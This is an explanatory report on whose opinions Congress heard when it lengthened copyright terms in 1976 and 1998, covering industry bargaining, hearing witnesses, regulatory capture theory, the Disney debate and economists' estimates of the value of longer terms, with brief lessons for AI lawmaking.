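# Whom lawmakers listen to when they write technology law: the extension of copyright terms and its lessons for AI

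## How lawmakers gather opinions, and what the length of copyright decides

Copyright is a set of exclusive rights that the law gives to the author of a book, song, film or other creative work. The University of Nebraska's *Duration of copyright* lists five in American law: the rights to copy the work, create derivative works, distribute copies, perform the work in public and display it in public. A derivative work is a new work based on an older one, such as a film of a novel or a new arrangement of a song. Authors can sell their rights, so the owner is often a publisher, studio or record company. After the author's death, the owner may be a grandchild.

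Copyright lasts for a limited number of years, called the copyright term. When the term ends, the work enters the public domain, which also includes works that copyright never covered, and anyone may copy, perform or adapt it without permission. A school can stage a play without paying royalties, a rival publisher can sell a cheap edition of a novel, and a novelist can retell a story from the villain's side. Each year that a legislature adds to the term gives owners another year of income and control, and makes readers and later creators wait another year to use the work freely.

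How long copyright should last depends partly on facts. Economists can study whether a longer term leads people to write more books, persuades owners to restore old films or brings in money from abroad. It also depends on a value judgement about how much each interest should count, which facts alone cannot settle. Suppose everyone agreed that 20 more years of copyright would bring one extra novel for every hundred now written and add a dollar to the price of every old one. They could still disagree about whether the change was worth making, because that depends on how much a new novel matters compared with a cheap old one, and on whether an author's heirs have a claim to the money regardless of its effect on literature.

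Lawmakers have to make that judgement, and they hear from only some people before they do. In this report, opinion-givers are the people or bodies whose views lawmakers seek or receive while making a law. Legislators now writing rules for artificial intelligence (AI) also depend on opinion-givers, but most of those rules are too new for anyone to know their effects. By contrast, Congress has lengthened the copyright term four times since 1790, and economists have had time to measure some of what followed.

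Political arguments often mix factual claims with value judgments. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Copyright Term Extension Act of 1996* (1996) was a report on a forerunner of the 1998 Act, the Sonny Bono Copyright Term Extension Act, which added 20 years to copyright terms. In its opening paragraph, the committee predicted that a longer term would stimulate new works and in the long run enlarge the public domain. It also wrote of creators who "deserve to benefit fully from the exploitation of their works". Researchers can test the prediction, but not the claim about what creators deserve. Senator Brown, who dissented, also made both kinds of claim. He called it absurd to think that the existing term gave authors too little incentive, and he held that copyright exists mainly for the public's benefit and only secondarily to reward authors. Good evidence on incentives could have settled whether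 Brown or the majority was right about the existing term, but not their disagreement over whom copyright should mainly serve.

### The terms Congress has set

The terms below come from *Eldred v. Ashcroft* (2003), in which the Supreme Court upheld the 1998 Act. The last column applies each act to an invented author who finishes and publishes a novel at 30, renews the copyright whenever the law requires it, and dies at 75.

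| Act | Term for a named author | Protection for the invented novel |
|---|---|---|
| 1790 | 14 years from publication, plus 14 if the author is still alive | 28 years |
| 1831 | 28 years from publication, plus 14 on renewal | 42 years |
| 1909 | 28 years from publication, plus 28 on renewal | 56 years |
| 1976 | The author's life plus 50 years | 95 years |
| 1998 | The author's life plus 70 years | 115 years |

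Because companies have no lifespan to count from, Congress set fixed copyright terms for works that employees create on the job. In 1976 it set the term at 75 years from publication or 100 from creation, whichever ends sooner, and in 1998 it raised those figures to 95 and 120.

All four extensions were also retroactive. Congress gave the longer term to existing works that were still in copyright (in 1831, only to those still in their first 14-year term). A work published before 1978 and still in copyright got 75 years from publication under the 1976 Act and 95 under the 1998 Act. According to Middle Tennessee State University's account of the case, the 1998 Act in practice stopped works from entering the public domain from 1999 until 2019. Retroactive extension is harder to defend than a longer term for future works, because no reward can induce an author to write a book that already exists.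 Its supporters need other justifications, such as money for restoring old films, equal treatment of old and new authors, or income from abroad.

### Seven ways of asking

Members of Congress are not experts on most of what they legislate about, and they rely on outsiders to inform them (Ban, Park and You, 2025, *How Congress Gathers Information*). Copyright is a notorious case. *Copyright Legislation and Technological Change* (Litman, 1989) opens with one congressman reminding another that copyright is "a highly technical subject" which the ordinary member is not qualified to handle.

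Lawmakers can let the affected industries bargain with each other and then enact the deal. Tushnet (2026), in notes on the American act of 1976, records that jukebox makers, printers and cable operators each got something. She summarises Litman's account that organised groups that turned up got exceptions for themselves, while nobody considered the interests of those who stayed away. A committee can instead invite witnesses to a hearing and question them. In *How Are Politicians Informed?* (2023), Ban, Park and You counted 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 congressional hearings between 1960 and 2018, or about ten a hearing.

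Governments also commission experts, typically economists or lawyers, to study a question and report before ministers decide. Advisory committees are more permanent. Officials appoint their members, often from the trades concerned, and consult them repeatedly. In an open consultation, the government publishes a proposal and invites comments from anyone. In joint drafting, officials write the text together with companies and other interested parties. A citizens' assembly is a group chosen by lot to mirror the population, whose members hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations.

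Lawmakers often combine these ways of gathering opinions. During work on the 1996 bill, libraries and copyright owners negotiated over what libraries could do with old works during the added 20 years of copyright. The chairman of a House subcommittee asked the Register of Copyrights, who heads the federal Copyright Office, to oversee the talks and to make an independent recommendation if they failed.

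### Why a hundred firms can outweigh a nation

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (Olson, 1965) that sharing an interest does not lead the members of a large group to band together to defend it, even when they all agree about the goal. If the group wins a favourable law, every member benefits, including those who did nothing to get it, and in a large group one person's effort or subscription makes no noticeable difference to the result. A self-interested member therefore does best to leave the work to others, and since all the members can reason this way, the work does not get done.

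Suppose a rule costs the public $100 million a year and passes the same sum to 100 firms. Each firm gains $1 million, while each of 270 million people, roughly the population of the United States in the late 1990s, loses 37 cents. A campaign that raised the rule's chances by ten percentage points would be worth $100,000 a year to a single firm, but one that lowered them by as much would be worth less than four cents a year to a single citizen, less than the price of a stamp for a letter to Congress. The firms have a concentrated interest because each member of a small group has much at stake. The public's interest is just as large in total, but it is diffuse, meaning that it is split among so many people that nobody has enough at stake to justify spending an afternoon on the issue.

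The firms have a free-rider problem too, because each would like the other 99 to pay. Olson thought this was manageable in small groups. In his later dictionary entry *collective action* (2008), he explains that a member who acts alone keeps a tenth of the gain in a group of ten identical members, but only a millionth in a group of a million. A few firms can also watch one another and reach an agreement. Of 421 trade associations in the American metal products industry that Olson cites, 153 had fewer than 20 members. Large groups do sometimes organise, but they need what he calls selective incentives, which reward or penalise individuals according to whether they contribute. Some trade unions, for example, made membership a condition of the job, and doctors' associations offer journals, referrals and insurance. Consumers have nothing comparable, and Olson knew of no major country where most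 of them belonged to an organisation that worked mainly for their interests.

Business as a whole has the same troubles as other large groups, and Olson noted that it had failed to stop social-welfare legislation and progressive taxation in the same decades in which single industries were winning tariffs and tax loopholes. His prediction is strongest where one organised trade faces an unorganised public, and much weaker where two organised trades face each other. He also thought his theory was of little use for charities and churches, whose members may not be pursuing their own gain.

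Copyright extension looks like a textbook case of concentrated benefits and diffuse costs. A 2007 post on the Technology Liberation Front blog argued that retroactive extension earns a few companies and wealthy heirs millions of dollars and costs anyone else perhaps a few dollars a year. The post was replying to the law professor Lawrence Lessig, who blamed politicians' need for campaign money. Campaign finance reform should help a lot if Lessig was right, but if the blogger was right, influence would pass to whoever was well organised in some other way. Lessig himself mentioned that Britain and Japan were also considering extensions, which is hard to explain mainly by how Americans pay for elections.

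### When is it capture?

George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, turned this reasoning into a theory of regulation in 1971. He drew on Olson's conclusion that compact groups of producers organise more successfully, according to ProMarket (2021). Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that regulation is normally "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". His favourite example was the American quota on imported oil, which cost the public $5 billion a year in higher prices, though the industry would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash. He thought refiners preferred the quota because they would have had to share a cash subsidy with every newcomer. Stigler acknowledged that some rules burden an industry, such as heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards, but considered them exceptional.

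Economists and lawyers came to call this regulatory capture. Carrigan and Coglianese observe in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the phrase never appears in Stigler's article. An admirer of the article, writing in ProMarket, lists that famous sentence first among its weaknesses because it claims too much.

Knowing who gained from a law is weak evidence of who was behind it, because nearly every law makes somebody richer. Stigler, however, held that one should deduce a law's real purpose from its effects, and so identify its backers by who gained. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define capture more strictly, as the repeated steering of regulation away from the public interest and towards the regulated industry by the industry's own intent and action. They call an industry's gain from a rule "deeply insufficient" evidence of capture,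 because the gain might be a coincidence, a mistake or a by-product of a rule that serves the public. Daniel Carpenter adds in the chapter *Detecting and Measuring Capture* that a match between a rule and an industry's wishes may reflect ordinary representation. Anyone who alleges capture should set out an account of the public interest that critics could refute, show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry, and show that the industry deliberately pushed hard enough to have caused a good part of the move.

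Carpenter and Moss concede that such a high bar will miss some real cases, but they prefer it to the usual practice. Copyright supports their caution, because lobbying followed by a favorable law does not show which motive led lawmakers to pass it. In 1993 the European Union told its members to protect works for the author's life plus 70 years, but to protect foreign works no longer than their home countries did, under what is called the rule of the shorter term. American works would then lose protection in Europe 20 years before European ones. Film studios wanted a longer American term, but a senator with no interest in studios might also have wanted one so that American songwriters would keep earning European royalties. Patrick Leahy, who had doubted the case for extension at the committee's hearing, gave the European change as one of his reasons for later supporting it.

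The first of the three tests is the hardest to apply to copyright, because any account of the public interest contains a value judgement. Someone who believes that authors' families deserve 70 years of royalties will not see the 1998 extension as a departure from the public interest, however hard the studios lobbied. In another article for ProMarket, Carpenter suggests using the statutes that Congress has passed as one possible yardstick. That works for judging whether an agency has bent a statute to suit an industry, but not for judging whether Congress wrote the wrong statute.

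Legal scholars have already applied the argument to AI. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, cites Olson and Stigler in warning that "the Googles and Facebooks of the world" will probably shape the rules meant to constrain them, and prefers to leave most new technology to general law and the courts. The forecast is reasonable, but as stated it rests on theory rather than on the history of any particular AI statute. Carpenter and Moss would also resist the remedy. They distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no rule or a wholly different one, from weak capture, where industry pressure has reduced a rule's benefit but the public still gains on balance. They suspect that weak capture is common and strong capture much rarer. Weak capture is a reason to repair a rule.

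### Who ought to have a say

There are at least four serious answers, and people who hold them are often thinking of different parts of the job.

People who favor listening first to the affected parties argue that those parties have useful knowledge. A publisher knows how long a book keeps selling, and a librarian knows which forgotten books scholars ask for. They also have to comply with whatever Congress enacts, and a rule drafted without them may be unworkable from the start. In this spirit, Leahy asked the copyright industries and the libraries to continue "crafting the best balance possible" between them.

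Others trust independent experts, because an expert with nothing to gain can test the claims of people with a stake in the outcome. When the talks over libraries stalled, Senators Simon and Kennedy sided with the Register of Copyrights, whom they called a "disinterested and expert observer". They argued that she had heard every side and that her opinion deserved particular weight. But Carpenter warns that universities depend increasingly on government and corporate money, and that no profession is immune to unconscious bias. Even an expert who can say how many books a longer copyright term will produce has no special authority on what those books are worth to everyone else.

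Advocates of the general public start from that last point. They say that weighing an heir's income against a reader's access takes no technical training, and that the people who will live under the rule and pay for it have the best claim to decide. Stigler, who did not idealize politics, was sure that voters would have rejected the oil quotas in a direct and informed vote. He also explained that such votes are rare because it would be far too expensive for everybody to study and vote on every such question, so citizens leave the work to representatives with wide discretion.

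The remaining camp thinks this is as it should be, because voters choose representatives to make these judgements and can dismiss them afterwards, while the constitution sets limits that judges enforce. The American Constitution permits copyright only for "limited Times". Even the challengers in *Eldred*, who were people and businesses that built on public-domain works, conceded that judges should not choose between 50 years and 70, and attacked only the extension of existing copyrights. The Supreme Court rejected that attack, declining to second-guess Congress's policy judgements, "however debatable or arguably unwise they may be". The ruling leaves those judgements to Congress, but a senator who knows nothing about publishing still has to learn about it from somebody, and the ruling does not settle whom lawmakers should hear first.

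## Whom Congress heard before it lengthened copyright in 1976 and 1998

Congress took 21 years to replace its copyright law of 1909, and for much of that time it left authors, publishers, film studios and others with an economic interest in copyright to negotiate the new text among themselves. Litman (1987), in *Copyright, Compromise, and Legislative History*, reviewed the official record of the 1976 Act, which includes more than 30 studies, 18 committee reports and at least 19 bills. For many provisions, she found that Congress had adopted the negotiated wording, with no evidence that any member had intended anything in particular by it. Lawyers now treat the act "as if it were a sacred text", according to Band (2026), in *The 1976 Act Could Have Been Very Different*. But in 1967, Representative Paul Jones told the House that members of its Judiciary Committee had admitted to him that they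 did not know what was in the bill.

### Bargaining over the 1976 Act

Attempts to revise copyright law between 1924 and 1940 all failed. In 1965 Abraham Kaminstein, the Register of Copyrights, told a Senate subcommittee that this was because the interests of creators and users were so tangled, and clashed so sharply on particular points, that a general revision could hardly ever win the consensus it needed. His predecessor had therefore set out to settle as many disputes as possible before a bill reached Congress. Starting in 1955, the Copyright Office used money from Congress to produce 35 studies, which it sent to a panel of lawyers for the interested parties. The panel eventually grew to more than a hundred people. The Register made proposals, the panel objected, and he made new ones.

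The length of copyright was part of the trade. In 1961 Kaminstein suggested keeping the old system of two successive terms and lengthening the second from 28 years to 48. He also wanted to limit outright sales of a copyright to 20 years, after which the rights would return to the author. Publishers and studios objected. By 1964 his draft gave authors a single term of life plus 50 years and let them cancel a sale after 35 years, but the opposition was still strong. Book publishers, music publishers, songwriters and an authors' group finally reached a deal in April 1965, according to notes on a law conference, the *29th Annual BTLJ BCLT Spring Symposium* (2026). Authors kept the right to cancel, and in return the companies got a broader definition of works made for hire that included some freelance work. Authors cannot cancel sales of those works, because the law treats the company as the author.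 The Motion Picture Association told Congress that its members could "learn to live with" the package and would strongly oppose any change to their disadvantage.

After that, the term was hard to change. In 1975 a Justice Department witness proposed a shorter term, but successive Registers advised Congress not to alter the package, and Congress enacted it almost unchanged. Litman describes several other disputes that ended the same way.

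| Dispute | Main parties | Settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Length and ownership of copyright | Authors and songwriters against publishers and film studios | Life plus 50 years; authors may cancel a sale after 35 years, except for works made for hire |
| Music in jukeboxes | Composers and music publishers against jukebox operators | A flat royalty of $8 a year for each jukebox |
| Programmes on cable television | Film studios and broadcasters against cable operators | Cable systems may carry programmes without the owner's consent if they pay a royalty |
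| Copying for the classroom | Authors and publishers against teachers' organisations | A clause on fair use, whose wording both sides accepted while disagreeing about its meaning |
| Books printed abroad | Publishers against American book manufacturers | A rule favouring American printing survived, on terms the two trades had agreed |

Congress accepted some of these deals against its own judgement. The Copyright Office and the Departments of Justice, State and Commerce all opposed the printing rule, and the committees in both chambers saw little justification for it in principle. They kept it because the publishers and the printers had reached an agreement. Members were also tired of settling disputes between interest groups. Representative Robert Drinan told one set of witnesses that he wished they would "settle your differences and come to us with a compromise". The subject was complicated,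 previous bills had failed, and a text that every organised group could tolerate had a good chance of passing.

Litman distinguishes this from lobbying. Members of Congress generally refused to take sides on the substance and sent lobbyists to talk to their opponents. Members sometimes pressured groups to negotiate. When the jukebox operators refused, the chairman of the House Judiciary Committee suggested making them fully liable, and the committee sent its lawyer to Chicago to look for a deal. Some of the groups in the negotiations had no money for lobbyists and gave nothing to campaigns. Litman deliberately leaves open whether Congress had improperly handed its power to the people it was supposed to regulate or had found an ingenious way to legislate on a subject that no member could master.

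The method gave composers and teachers a hearing they might not otherwise have had, but it did nothing for people who had no organisation to send. Litman points out that the act gave authors very broad rights, covering uses that nobody had yet invented, and left everyone else to bargain for exemptions. Companies that would depend on future technologies could not attend. Ordinary readers had only teachers and librarians to speak for them, and only on some matters. This matters particularly for the copyright term, because authors, publishers and studios all stood to gain from a longer one, while the users who did attend wanted exemptions. A group that has won an exemption has much less reason to care how long everyone else must wait for a copyright to expire.

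Congress legislated in much the same way when it passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act in October 1998, the same month as the term extension. The film studios badly wanted legal protection for digital locks, such as the encryption on DVDs, and a new treaty required its members to provide it. Rosen recounts in *The Steamboat Willie Smokescreen* that telecoms and technology companies would not accept the bill without concessions. Some courts had held operators of online bulletin boards liable for pirated files they did not know about, and the companies wanted protection from such rulings. The copyright industries gave way, and under section 512 of the copyright statute a platform is not liable for infringing material that its users upload if it is unaware of the infringement and removes the material after the owner complains. Olson's theory would predict roughly this result when two organised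 trades oppose each other. The Copyright Office concluded in 2020 that the arrangement had tilted against copyright owners, and Rosen argues that small owners suffer most because they cannot afford to keep searching for copies and sending complaints.

### Who testified for a longer term

Congress relied more on ordinary hearings for the other law of October 1998, the term extension. The Senate Judiciary Committee held its hearing on 20 September 1995 and called six witnesses. Bruce Lehman, the Commissioner of Patents and Trademarks, and Marybeth Peters, the Register of Copyrights, spoke for the Administration. Jack Valenti, president of the Motion Picture Association of America, spoke for the film studios. Two witnesses were songwriters: Alan Menken, who had composed the music for several Disney films and represented a group called AmSong, and Patrick Alger, president of the Nashville Songwriters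 Association. Peter Jaszi, a law professor at American University, was the only opponent.

The committee also received 24 written statements, which sort roughly as follows.

| Writers | Number | Who they were |
|---|---|---|
| Music | 11 | The American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers (ASCAP), which collects royalties when businesses and broadcasters play its members' songs; the music publishers' association; the Songwriters Guild; Donaldson Publishing; Bob Dylan, Don Henley, Carlos Santana, Stephen Sondheim and Mike Stoller; relatives of the composers Henry Mancini and Arnold Schoenberg |
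| Other creators and owners | 5 | Graphic artists, writers, travel writers, a literary agency and a coalition of creators and copyright owners |
| Libraries and film scholars | 3 | The American Library Association, the American Film Heritage Association and the Society for Cinema Studies |
| Law professors | 2 | William Patry, and Dennis Karjala on behalf of 45 professors of intellectual property law |
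| Others | 3 | Senator Christopher Dodd, Lawrence Technology and Lisa Brownlee |

The House had begun its hearings earlier, on 1 June 1995, in a courthouse in Pasadena, near Hollywood (House Judiciary Committee, *Copyright Term, Film Labeling, and Film Preservation Legislation*, 1995). One panel consisted of Valenti, the lyricist Marilyn Bergman, the head of the National Music Publishers' Association and the curator of a university film archive, who was there because the hearings also covered a film preservation bill. Valenti told the subcommittee that Europe was "girding its economic loins" and that America had to match it. The subcommittee also heard from the record producer Quincy Jones, Administration officials and law professors who opposed the bill. In June 1997 it held another hearing on the subject, which also covered two music-licensing questions.

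Copyright owners and their allies outnumbered opponents by a wide margin, though Congress did hear both sides. The Senate's six witnesses included no economist and no consumer organisation. The most obvious reason for the imbalance is that Orrin Hatch, who chaired the committee, had introduced the bill, and a chairman has the main say in whom a committee invites. Ban, Park and You, who studied congressional witnesses, found that partisan considerations influence how much committees turn to outsiders and which outsiders they call. Party explains little here, however, because the bill had sponsors and opponents in both parties. Their finding that some kinds of witness supply much more analytical information than others fits better. A songwriter can describe what royalties mean to a family but is unlikely to know whether 20 more years of them would change how many songs Americans write.

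### The majority's reasons

The committee relied most on the European Union's 1993 decision to adopt life plus 70 years and the rule of the shorter term. The Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, requires only life plus 50 years, but it allows both the longer term and the rule.

Under the law as it stood in 1995, Germany would protect the songs of a German composer who died in 1990 until the end of 2060, but those of an American composer who died the same year only until the end of 2040. If Congress added 20 years to the U.S. term, the American's heirs would collect German royalties until 2060 too. Peters thought life plus 70 would probably become the world standard eventually, and she advised Congress to set an example for other countries rather than wait to be forced to change.

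The committee argued from this that the country would lose part of its trade advantage if Congress did nothing. It put foreign sales by American copyright industries at about $40 billion in 1994. That figure is much too large for the purpose because it covers all foreign sales, including those of new films and software. A film released in 1994 would earn the same in Germany in 1995 under either term. Only works old enough to lose their protection could be affected, and the committee did not estimate what those earned. It also did not compare the extra royalties from Europe with what Americans would pay for 20 more years of copyright at home. Most of that money would go to American owners, so the country as a whole would not lose it, but the people paying it would still be worse off.

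The committee next argued that the existing term no longer reliably supported authors' families. Congress had long accepted, it wrote, that copyright should support an author and at least one generation of heirs, but people were now living longer and having children later. Its example was Walter Donaldson, a songwriter who died in 1947. Under a term of life plus 50 years, all his songs would have entered the public domain at the end of 1997, while his daughter Ellen was still running the business that published them. The publishing company bearing the family's name had sent the committee one of the 24 statements. The family argument rests on the value judgement that a daughter ought to keep receiving the income.

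Video cassettes, cable channels and the internet had given old works longer commercial lives, and Peters told the senators that the question was "who should benefit from these increased commercial uses?" The committee similarly decided that copyright owners should. It reasoned that an author who expected the longer term could charge a publisher more for the rights, and that studios and publishers would use income from old successes to pay for risky new work.

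Lastly, old films and recordings were decaying. Digitizing them would be expensive, and the committee thought that few owners would pay for it if anyone could then copy the result for almost nothing. Another 20 years of copyright would give owners time to recover the cost. This was the best reason given for a retroactive extension, because somebody still had to do the work of preserving old films. But the bill gave the extra years to every owner, including those who let their films decay.

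### Two dissents, and why the objections changed so little

Senator Hank Brown, a Republican from Colorado, went through the majority's reasons one at a time. He asked whether Hemingway would have written another book for the promise of 20 more years of royalties, and pointed out that many of the authors whose copyrights the bill would extend were dead. The money would go to the current rights holders, often companies that had bought the rights. He found nothing in the hearing record to suggest that the bill would produce more or better works. He added that new works draw on the public domain, as when Disney took *Snow White* from the Brothers Grimm. He also noted that seven new editions of Willa Cather's *My Ántonia* appeared the year after it came out of copyright, at prices from $2 to $24.

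Brown also thought the talk of matching Europe was a pretext. American law already protected works made for hire for 75 years from publication, while the nearest European equivalent lasted 70. Adding 20 years would widen the gap. He proposed an amendment to deny the extension to corporate copyright owners, and the committee voted it down 12 to 4.

That vote is weaker evidence of the senators' motives than Brown believed, because European law treats films differently. A film's copyright there lasts until 70 years after the death of the last survivor among its director, screenwriters, dialogue writers and composer. If the last of them died in 1990, Europe would protect a 1950 European film until the end of 2060. For an American film with the same dates, the rule of the shorter term would end European protection in 2025 under the existing law and in 2045 under the bill. The committee was therefore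 right that the extension would bring film studios more protection in Europe, though Brown was right about works that European law credits to a company rather than to named individuals.

Herb Kohl, a Democrat from Wisconsin, concentrated on prices. He said that the publisher Scribner's had survived its last years by selling expensive editions of Hemingway, and that some regional theatres could not afford the licensing fees for the great American musicals. He admitted that the trade argument had some force, but complained that "we still have no idea of the magnitude of this windfall" or of who would get it. He accepted that songwriters' heirs might be decent, hardworking people, but did not think this entitled them to 20 more years of royalties, at the public's expense, for work that others had done.

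The committee approved the bill on 23 May 1996 by 15 votes to 3. Only Jon Kyl, a Republican, joined Brown and Kohl in voting against it. The professors and the dissenters persuaded so few committee members partly because they were attacking an argument on which the majority did not much depend. Their best point was that a longer term would hardly encourage anybody to write. Opponents who wrote to the House committee called the added incentive "speculative (and at best minimal)", and even suggested that Disney might have been slower to make *The Lion King* if it had not been worried about losing its copyright in Mickey Mouse. The majority replied with reasoning about incentives but cited no study of them. But a senator could concede the point and still vote for the bill because of European royalties or the Donaldson family.

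The costs were also hard to see. Congress's budget office estimated that the government would spend less than $500,000 over several years, to update the Copyright Office's printed materials. The office's job was to estimate costs to governments and new obligations on the private sector, so it didn't count higher prices for readers. The 45 professors had warned of those prices but gave no total to compare with the $40 billion in exports. Ellen Donaldson could explain what she would lose, but a teacher who would have staged a cheap production of a 1920s musical in 2005 did not yet know that she had anything at stake.

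The critics did better when they asked for something small. The original bill would have kept unpublished works from before 1978 in copyright for at least another ten years. These were mostly letters, diaries and photographs, some from the 1800s, with heirs nobody could find. Librarians and scholars objected. A professor from Vermont wrote to Patrick Leahy, one of her senators, who raised her letter at the hearing. The committee removed the provision, so most of those papers could still become freely usable in 2003. No influential owner was fighting to keep old diaries under copyright, and Peters, whom the senators trusted, agreed with the scholars.

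Karjala (2002), who had submitted the statement for the 45 professors, reads the record much more harshly in *Judicial Review of Copyright Term Extension Legislation*. He argues that Congress listened to a small number of people who owned old but still valuable copyrights and gave them a windfall. He notes that nobody asked Congress for a longer term for future works alone, a request one would expect from people mainly interested in encouraging authors. Congress also left out the usual clause that would have kept the extension for new works in force if judges struck down the one for old works.

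These observations are good evidence of what the witnesses wanted but weaker evidence of why senators agreed. Leahy, for example, supported the extension only after the committee had met some of his objections and more European countries had adopted the longer term, which is consistent with the reasons he gave. Karjala was hardly a neutral reader, since he had lost the argument in 1995 and wrote his article to support the challenge then before the Supreme Court.

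### Deals with libraries and restaurants

The 1998 bill went through hearings, but bargaining like that of 1976 resumed whenever an organised group opposed it. The first such group was libraries, which worried that 20 more years of copyright would keep people from using old works that nobody was selling. Copyright owners feared that libraries would copy works they could have bought. The committee wrote a temporary compromise into the bill while the two sides kept talking. It let a library or school copy a work for preservation, teaching or research during the last 20 years of its copyright, if the work was not in normal commercial use and the library or school could not find a copy at a reasonable price. An owner could block this by notifying the Copyright Office that either condition was not met.

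Libraries wanted to display and perform such works as well, so that scholars could consult them by computer, and Peters supported them. The 1998 Act allowed this, although it dropped teaching from the list of permitted purposes. Scholars benefited, but a theatre company or a publisher of cheap paperbacks could not use the provision.

Restaurants and bars had more power because they had a determined ally. A bar that played the radio to its customers could owe money to ASCAP and one or two similar organizations, and owners complained that they had no practical way to contest the fees. Brown and Senator Strom Thurmond tried to attach relief to the term bill in 1996. Hatch wanted no unrelated amendments, and the committee voted 12 to 6 to set theirs aside.

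Representative James Sensenbrenner refused to let the term extension proceed without a change to music licensing. "If they want to separate the two issues, it won't happen," he told a reporter. According to Karjala, the licensing change had no majority in either the House subcommittee or the Senate committee and could not have passed by itself. The National Restaurant Association and ASCAP eventually reached a compromise. Congress passed the two measures together, and many restaurants, bars and shops gained the right to play broadcast music without paying.

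Karjala estimates that the quarrel over restaurants delayed the extension by two or three years. In the meantime, works published from 1920 to 1922 entered the public domain, a public benefit that none of the participants had intended. Congress had justified the extension largely by the need to keep in step with Europe, but the restaurant exemption it accepted to get the extension passed led the European Union to complain to the World Trade Organization. In 2000 a WTO panel found that the exemption broke American trade obligations.

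Both chambers passed the bill on 7 October 1998. The Senate approved it by unanimous consent, which means that no senator objected. In the House, Sensenbrenner moved to suspend the rules and pass it, a procedure that limits debate and rules out amendments from the floor (Congressional Record, 1998). The House agreed by voice vote, in which members call out together and their individual votes are not recorded. President Clinton signed the act on 27 October. It was named after Sonny Bono, a singer turned congressman who had supported the measure and died earlier that year. Congress often passes uncontroversial bills this way, which saves time. But it left no record of individual votes on final passage for voters who wanted to punish or reward a representative for extending copyright.

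### Was Disney behind it?

Critics called the law the Mickey Mouse Protection Act. In the usual story, Disney saw that its copyright in *Steamboat Willie*, the 1928 cartoon that introduced Mickey to the public, was about to expire, and persuaded Congress to save it. *The Mouse That Ate the Public Domain* (Sprigman, 2002) opens with Disney's representatives arriving in Washington to seek help. ProMarket reports that 19 of the bill's sponsors, including nine of the twelve in the Senate, had received donations from Disney. Early doubters of the story included Martin (2002), a defender of the act, who listed the claim that Disney had engineered it among ten myths about copyright.

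The law professor Zvi Rosen reviewed the legislative history and argues in *Who Framed Mickey Mouse?* (2024) that songwriters' heirs and their advocates led a broad coalition for the 1998 extension, though he accepts that Disney wanted it and lobbied for it. His shorter article on *Steamboat Willie* traces the American campaign to 1993, the year of the European decision, when songwriters and their families were pressing for a longer term through ASCAP. The Disney lobbying he singles out took place in early 1998, when its chief executive, Michael Eisner, met with the Senate majority leader, Trent Lott. By then the bill had been before Congress for three years, and the Senate committee had approved an earlier version by 15 votes to 3. Rosen also does not find Disney among the groups that pushed for the 1976 extension, of which the Church of Christ, Scientist was one of the most active.

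The Senate's list of statements supports the same conclusion, since 11 of the 24 came from the music business or from composers' families. The dates on which copyrights were due to end also suggest that song owners had far more reason to hurry than Disney. Popular songs from the early 1920s were already losing protection each New Year while Congress argued about music licensing for restaurants. *Steamboat Willie* would have stayed protected until the end of 2003 under the old law.

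The donations are weaker evidence than they seem, because a large company gives money to many politicians, and the number of sponsors who received some means little without the number of other members who did. Rosen's evidence is limited too. Disney did not need to testify to be heard, because Valenti spoke for the big studios, and a private conversation with the majority leader may have mattered a good deal in a year when the bill was stuck. Rosen himself says that the lobbying surely helped. He also thinks that the fuss over Mickey Mouse has distracted people from how Google and other platforms profit from creators' work today, and a reader who disagrees may suspect him of being too easy on the studios.

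On the central point, his account is more convincing than the popular one, and it better explains the outcome. A senator might have hesitated to do a favour for a single film company, but would have found it much harder to turn away Bob Dylan, Henry Mancini's widow and a songwriter's daughter. Rosen and Karjala have little sympathy for each other's side, but they agree that owners of old songs did much to bring the extension about. Olson's argument still holds if Disney is replaced by a coalition, because the coalition also had a concentrated interest and the public's was still diffuse.

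## Whether longer copyright produces more new works

The senators who recommended the extension predicted that it would lead people to create more, but they cited no study of whether it would. In May 2002, 17 economists filed a brief supporting a Supreme Court challenge to the 1998 Act. Five had won the Nobel prize, and their politics ranged from Kenneth Arrow's to Milton Friedman's. Akerlof, Arrow and colleagues (2002), in *The Copyright Term Extension Act of 1998*, worked out how much the extra years were worth to an author deciding whether to write.

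### What 20 more years are worth to an author

A dollar received in the future is worth less than a dollar today. At 7% interest, 93 cents invested today grows to a dollar in a year, so the present value of a dollar due in a year, as economists call it, is 93 cents. A dollar due in 80 years has a present value of less than half a cent, and one due in 100 years about an eighth of a cent.

Akerlof and colleagues imagined an author who writes a book and lives for another 30 years. She and her heirs would collect royalties for 80 years under the old term of life plus 50, and for 100 years under the 1998 Act. If the book earned $10,000 a year and the interest rate were 7%, the old copyright would be worth about $142,200 on the day she finished writing. The extra 20 years would add about $470, or 0.33%. Making the copyright perpetual would add another 0.12%.

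The result depends heavily on the interest rate. The economists calculated the figures in the table below for 5%, 7% and 10%. The top row uses their formula with a lower rate.

| Interest rate | Gain to an individual author (80 years to 100) | Gain on a work made for hire (75 years to 95) |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 4.6% | 5.5% |
| 5% | 1.28% | 1.65% |
| 7% | 0.33% | 0.47% |
| 10% | 0.04% | 0.07% |

Akerlof and colleagues thought that an interest rate of 7% above inflation was realistic and perhaps too low, because investors demand a high return on something as uncertain as a new book. Their other assumption, that royalties would stay level for a century, favored the extension. If royalties shrank by 3% a year, the gain at 7% interest would be about 0.03%. Most works do earn less over time. Before 1976, owners renewed fewer than 15% of copyrights, although renewal cost only a few dollars. While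 the bill was pending, Congress had rough values for works of the 1920s and 1930s from the Congressional Research Service's *Copyright Term Extension* (1998). Drawing on that report, the economists reported that even among renewed copyrights, only 11% of those in books, 12% in music and 26% in films still had commercial value.

Retroactive extension rewards works that already exist, but Akerlof and colleagues found two indirect ways it might encourage new ones, both weak. Authors might expect Congress to keep extending copyright, but even a guaranteed perpetual term would be worth only that extra 0.12%. Studios might also spend the windfall on new films, as the Senate majority had hoped. The economists replied that a studio already makes every film it expects to earn more than the cost of the money, borrowing if necessary, and that extra cash would not make other films worth making. They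 allowed an exception for a poor artist who cannot borrow, but such a person is unlikely to own a copyright that is about to expire.

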